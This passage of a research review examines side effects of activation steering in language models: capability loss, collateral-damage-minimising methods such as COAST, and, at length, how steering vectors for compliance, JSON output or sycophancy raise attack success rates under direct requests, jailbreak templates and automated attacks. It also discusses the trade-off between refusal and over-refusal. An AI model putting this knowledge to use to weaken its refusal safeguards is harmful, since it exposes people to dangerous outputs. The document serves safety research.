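Other researchers still see promise in separating the vectors. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) also reports that adding several vectors together fails because they interfere with one another. Its method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, makes the vectors orthogonal so that a user can adjust several traits at once. Given the results for the Big Five, a developer using such sliders should measure every trait whenever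 one slider is moved.

### Knowledge, reasoning and specificity

Chen and Arditi found that post-hoc steering away from hallucination made a model lose many newly learned facts and lowered its MMLU score. In other experiments, the size of such losses depended on the strength and type of steering.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) shows how the effect on capabilities depends on steering strength. It covers 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. These features are directions that a separate network found in the model's activations. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5. Beyond that range, it fell sharply.

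Even within that range, some features had effects one would not expect from their names. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that other behaviour has not changed. In a preliminary test, Anthropic also found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of steering, so using prompts instead would not necessarily avoid the problem.

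The effect of steering on capabilities also depends on how researchers obtain the vector. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* compares five methods that reduce unnecessary refusals in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with a difference-of-means vector lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 percentage points in the largest model and by 3 in Qwen-7B, and barely changed it in the other two. It raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K by 5 points in the largest model. By contrast, a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely cut Qwen-7B's accuracy from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K.

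Goyal and Daumé use "general specificity" to mean that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. They also test control specificity, which means preserving behaviours closely related to the target, and robust specificity, which means preserving those behaviours under attack. For example, a model steered to refuse less often should still refuse harmful requests, and benchmarks such as MMLU cannot show whether it does.

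Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering damaged capabilities the most overall, lowering scores on all three of their benchmarks at the strengths they had chosen for use. But more selective steering does not always protect capabilities. The target method, for example, caused a large drop in MMLU scores when used to steer for honesty. MMLU was the most sensitive of the three benchmarks, so checking only that a model still chats well could miss a loss of knowledge.

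A judge that reads a model's answers can also miss changes in its decisions. *Persona Vectors in Games* steers models with vectors for altruism, forgiveness and expectations of others in standard strategic games. Steering changed both the models' moves and their stated reasons, but not always together. A model steered towards altruism could in principle talk more generously without playing more generously, so tests of traits should include choices with consequences where possible.

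### Limiting collateral change

The simplest way to limit damage is to choose the layer and coefficient more carefully. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats this as a search with a limit on acceptable losses. In symbols, the developer looks for the layer $\ell$ and coefficient $\alpha$ that solve

$$\max_{\ell,\,\alpha}\ G(\ell, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(\ell, \alpha) \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every benchmark } k$$

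where $G$ is the gain in the intended behaviour, $L_k$ is the loss on benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest loss the developer will accept. If a coefficient of 2 improves honesty by 20 points and costs 1 point on MMLU, while a coefficient of 3 improves it by 25 and costs 6, a developer with a limit of 2 points would choose the first. The method then confirms the choice on data that played no part in the search. Otherwise, a setting might look good only because it happened to suit the questions used to select it.

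Another option is to change the steering itself. Adding a vector moves the activation by the same distance whether or not the change interferes with something the model uses heavily. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give some changes a higher cost than others. They scale the activation $\mathbf{h}$ and the trait direction $\mathbf{d}$ to length one, then look for a new activation $\mathbf{x}$ of the same length with a chosen projection $c$ onto the trait direction. Many activations meet these conditions, and their method, COAST, looks for the one with the lowest collateral damage:

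$$J(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{h})^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{h}), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}$ is an activation from a sample of reference text, such as a general collection of documents. The matrix $\Sigma$ is large along directions where these activations are typically large, so the penalty is larger for changes along those directions.

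Take an activation of (0, 0.6, 0.8), a trait direction of (1, 0, 0) and a target projection of 0.6. Suppose changes to the second number cost nine times as much as changes to the other two. Rotating the activation straight towards the trait gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), at a cost of

$$0.6^2 + 9 \times 0.12^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.52$$

COAST would choose roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) instead. This has the same projection onto the trait, but the second number hardly moves, and the cost is

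$$0.6^2 + 9 \times 0.03^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.43$$

Four models were steered to comply with harmful requests and tested on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than those steered with plain vector addition. COAST slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4.0%.

But the straight rotation performed almost as well as COAST. Averaged over all steering strengths, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of COAST's in all four models, and COAST produced slightly more compliance in three of them. Most of the gain over vector addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which both methods do, and the cost matrix seems to add little.

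Nguyen and colleagues also report that higher collateral damage correlated with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The settings they compared differed in steering strength, and stronger steering tends to increase both the damage score and the loss of accuracy. The unweighted distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ might therefore have predicted accuracy just as well.

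### The missing evidence on preventative steering

No comparable matrix appears to exist for preventative steering. Tang and colleagues audited its side effects, but only on refusal. In other experiments, Chen and Arditi found little change in MMLU accuracy, and Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an evil vector did not stop a model from learning unrelated supervised tasks.

Grant and colleagues found that an evil vector protected against sycophancy much better than a sycophancy vector protected against malice. This is the best clue about how steering affects other traits. It resembles the asymmetry in the cross-effect matrix, so cosine similarity between vectors would probably be an unreliable guide to these effects too.

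The cancellation argument leads to a first guess about the matrix for preventative steering. If training offsets everything the vector adds, each side effect would have the opposite sign to the one measured while adding the vector. The same reversal would occur if the developer subtracted the vector from a finished model.

That guess could easily be wrong. Training changes the weights in many directions at once, and the result depends on the data as well as the vector. Cancellation also does not explain why Grant and colleagues' evil vector blocked the habit of writing in capitals.

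A direct test looks feasible. Training Qwen2.5-7B with each of the 47 directions that worked in it, at five coefficients each, would take about 59 GPU-hours at the speed of Grant and colleagues' runs, plus the time to generate and score the answers. The test would also need runs with no vector and runs with random vectors, to separate the effects of the trait direction from those of the training data and of steering in general.

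## Effects of steering on refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons or counterfeit money. A steering vector built for another purpose can weaken this refusal, or make the model refuse harmless requests too. Researchers usually measure weakened refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They use this term even when the requests don't include a jailbreak.

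### Vectors built for harmless aims

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use to make a product more useful. They built two vectors from harmless text for each of three older open models. The compliance vector, meant to stop needless refusals, came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. The JSON vector, meant to make the model answer in JSON, a data format that other software can read, came from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use that format.

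Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The researchers then gave the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

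The compliance result is not very surprising, because that vector points from refusing to complying and its training examples included no harmful requests that the model should still refuse. The JSON result is more worrying, because a file format has nothing to do with harm. But the size of both effects depends heavily on which model judges the responses. Xiong and colleagues used two judge models to measure how often each model refused requests from SorryBench, another set of harmful requests.

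| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B | Mistral | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The judges' refusal scores for the unsteered Llama-3-8B differ by 61 points, which is more than any effect of steering in the table. Both vectors reduce refusal in all three models whichever judge is used, but with the Mistral judge, the reduction from the JSON vector is only 3 to 5 points.

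In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested nine vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points when they made the requests directly. When they added one of two simple jailbreak templates, the change often exceeded 30 points, with a largest rise of 57 and a largest fall of 50. In Qwen2.5-14B, a vector for self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak and to 80% with one.

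Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks succeed more often, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them succeed less often. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Steering a finished model away from sycophancy may therefore also make it harder to jailbreak. But a trait's name is a poor guide to how steering will affect refusal, since a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made attacks succeed less often.

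Testing only direct requests can miss most of the loss in safety that steering causes. Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and tried to preserve safety by including examples of refusing harmful ones when they built the vectors. With a difference-of-means vector, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's safety score on direct harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. With jailbreak prompts added before the same requests, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Across all their methods and models, the change ranged from −0.10 to +0.05 on direct requests and from −0.30 to −0.05 with jailbreaks.

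Automated attacks, in which a program keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, also succeeded more often against steered models. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, one such attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. The attacker did not need access to the vector or need to know that the developer was using one.

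### How a vector affects refusal

A refusal usually starts with an apology, and the rest of an answer largely depends on its first few words. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models along a set of harmful answers. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly settled. If steering makes "I'm sorry" less likely as an opening, the model more often starts to answer. This may also explain the JSON result, because an answer that opens with a curly bracket doesn't open with an apology.

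Li and colleagues compared their vectors with the refusal direction, which they computed as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. Under one of the jailbreak templates, vectors that pointed against refusal raised attack success the most, with correlations below −0.9 in five of the six models. However, each model had only nine vectors, and Ong and colleagues found cosine similarity unreliable for predicting side effects in general.

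They then tested whether the overlap caused the change by removing each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before steering with it. To do this, they applied the ablation formula to the vectors instead of the activations.

Removing the overlap from the vectors reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B under the same template, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Most of the effect must therefore come from something other than the overlap.

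The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Another possible explanation is that almost any disturbance weakens refusal. Xiong and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that even random directions can break a model's safety training. This can't be the full explanation either, because some of Li and colleagues' vectors made the models safer.

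### False refusals and possible repairs

Vectors that strengthen refusal can make a model less useful. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success, but it also made Qwen models refuse harmless requests much more often. The self-awareness vector raised attack success and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off when steering along several refusal directions at a range of strengths. The test set was balanced so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Stronger steering raised both refusal rates. A low attack success rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has become better at recognising harm, because a model that refuses everything would score zero.

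A developer can limit the rise in harmful compliance by including refusals of harmful requests in the data used to make the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a new compliance vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 harmless requests paired with willing replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. Attack success on direct requests was 4% without steering, 36% with the original compliance vector and 5% with the new one. Under the automated attack, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%. With the new vector, the model refused 1% of harmless requests, compared with 2% without steering, but the low starting rate left little room for improvement.

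*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to sanitise an existing vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary vectors for sycophancy, short-sighted pursuit of rewards and even conciseness raised average attack success. The sanitised versions lowered it, often below the unsteered model's level, and changed false refusals only slightly. They also kept or strengthened the intended effect, so it seems that a vector's damage to refusal can be separated from its purpose.

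### An audit of preventative steering

These results do not transfer directly to preventative steering, which removes the vector before the model is used. Tang and colleagues appear to have been the first to audit refusal after this kind of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data full of either sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching vector at one layer. They tested 13 coefficients, from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3 in steps of 0.25, for a total of 78 combinations of model, trait and coefficient.

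After training, the researchers removed the vector and ran three safety tests. In HarmBench, a classifier labels each answer as harmful or not. In StrongREJECT, a judge model scores the answers against a rubric. They used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, and GPT-4 labelled each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In all three tests, a higher score means a less safe model.

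The hallucination vector greatly reduced attack success on HarmBench, although all three models still scored at least 70% for hallucination at a coefficient of 3:

| Model | Attack success, coefficient 0 | Attack success, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the fall in attack success happened at coefficients up to 1.25, where the vector had barely reduced hallucination and the models still scored above 96% for it.

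StrongREJECT scores fell in the same way. On XSTest, however, compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at about 25–30% in Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% in Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues conclude that steering restored refusal for the kinds of request in the other two tests but not for all unsafe requests. Differences in scoring may also partly explain the results, because a model that agrees to help and then writes something vague or useless could count as compliant on XSTest but not as harmful on HarmBench.

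The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. The table shows the change from a coefficient of 0 to 3.

| Model | HarmBench attack success | XSTest unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% to 48% | 42% to 59% |

With steering, StrongREJECT scores fell from 17% to 5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 67% to 61% in Qwen2.5-14B. For the 14B model, the StrongREJECT result alone suggests that steering made the model slightly safer, while the XSTest result alone suggests that it made the model considerably less safe.

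If the cancellation argument holds, we would expect lower attack success here, based on Li and colleagues' results for steering away from sycophancy. The smaller Qwen's results match this expectation on two of the three tests, but the other models' results do not clearly support it.

The usual checks would not have revealed any of these changes. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients. Llama's MMLU scores range from 58.0% to 62.9%, and this 4.9-point spread is compatible with the 2.1-point limit only if it combines the sycophancy and hallucination runs. In that case, the choice of training data also affected Llama's MMLU score somewhat.

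### How much of the change is due to chance

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Its HarmBench percentages are all consistent with a test of 159 requests. If that was the test size, Llama's harmful answers rose from 13 to 19 under sycophancy steering, which is the "46% relative increase" that Tang and colleagues report. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

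The changes under hallucination steering are far too large for that. Qwen2.5-7B would have gone from 115 harmful answers to 7, and the larger Qwen from 145 to 10. Llama's attack success rate reached a minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3, which would be 23 and 35 answers. Tang and colleagues treat this rise as a real reversal on weak evidence. In particular, the minimum is the lowest of 13 results, each from a different training run.

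### Protection or excessive caution

Even if the fall in attack success is real, steering may have prevented damage from fine-tuning rather than made these models safer than they were before it. Training on the hallucination data had badly damaged refusal. Without steering, the models trained on it had attack success rates of 61%, 72% and 91%, compared with 8%, 20% and 48% for the same models trained on the sycophancy data. Xiong and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless data can weaken safety training. Tang and colleagues say that much of steering's effect may come from preventing such damage.

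The paper doesn't give refusal results for the original models, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in attack success rate is prevention. For example, if the original Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 4%, steering restored that rate, but if it had a rate of 15%, steering made the model more inclined to refuse than it was originally.

The one-dimensional illustration suggests why refusal could recover before hallucination fell. If the training data add 10 units of hallucination but only 1 unit of willingness to answer harmful requests, and the vector supplies some of each, a small coefficient could cancel the whole change in refusal but only a small part of the added hallucination. The trait score is also capped at 100, so a model could become noticeably less prone to hallucination and still get almost the maximum score from the judge. Tang and colleagues' statement that the vector acts on refusal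 "more strongly than on hallucination itself" depends partly on these scales.

The hallucination vector may also involve refusal, because researchers extract it by comparing made-up answers with answers that aren't made up, and in many of the latter the model says it does not know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for "I don't know" answers and for refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more prompts that they had previously answered, and the effect was strongest in Llama.

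A vector that points towards hallucination may therefore also point away from refusal. If training compensates for the vector, the model will be more likely to refuse once it is removed. In the audit, the attack success rate fell least for Llama, which does not fit this explanation well. But Llama also started with the lowest rate, and fine-tuning may have changed how the models represent refusal.

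If this account is right, the steered models should also refuse more harmless requests. Tang and colleagues could have checked this with XSTest, which is mainly meant to catch exaggerated caution, but they scored only its unsafe prompts. Their audit therefore doesn't show whether a model with a 4.4% attack success rate would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model would answer that question normally, the steering would be very useful.

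The study by Tang and colleagues can't show which steering method is better for refusal, because they measured only the trait and coherence for post-hoc steering and ran none of the safety tests. Subtracting the vectors from the original models brought the trait scores below 6% and kept coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence dropped to 40% at a coefficient of 3.

### Why hallucination fell only partly

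The audit's high hallucination scores contrast with the result in Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). In that paper's fact-learning experiment, steering at every layer with a coefficient of 1.25 returned Qwen2.5-7B to its original level of hallucination, though the training data also differed from the audit's.

Some of the difference may come from the total strength of the steering. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a coefficient of 1.25 at every layer would add up to 35 by the last layer if the vectors all had the same length and direction. The real vectors vary between layers, so this is only a rough estimate, but the audit's coefficient of 3 may be weak by comparison.

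However, strength alone does not seem to explain the difference, because even a coefficient of 9 at layer 20 did little to limit hallucination in Grant and colleagues' experiments. The layers before the steered one may have kept learning the trait.

The choice of layer could also matter. *PERSONA* compared five layers for steering the finished Qwen2.5-7B towards ten personality traits. Layer 20 worked best on average and for eight of the traits. Tang and colleagues steered at layer 16 for hallucination. But the best layer for changing a finished model's answers may not be the best for changing what it learns. Grant and colleagues' poor result at layer 20 suggests that moving the vector there would not have solved the problem.

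The data probably account for part of the gap. Chen and Arditi trained the model on true facts, with hallucination as a by-product, while the audit used data chosen to produce hallucination, so the vector had much more to offset in the audit.

The effect of steering also depends on the trait. The same coefficient of 9 at one layer almost eliminated malice in Grant and colleagues' model, even though the data were full of it. Hallucination may be harder to capture in a single direction, because inventing a date, getting a name wrong and claiming to have read a document may not all have the same cause.

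Separating these causes would take four sets of training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, with each dataset steered at one layer and at every layer. The same models could then be given the refusal tests, which Chen and Arditi did not run. The published refusal results therefore cover only single-layer steering that left most of the hallucination in place. Steering strong enough to remove the remaining hallucination could also have a larger effect on refusal, either improving or worsening it.
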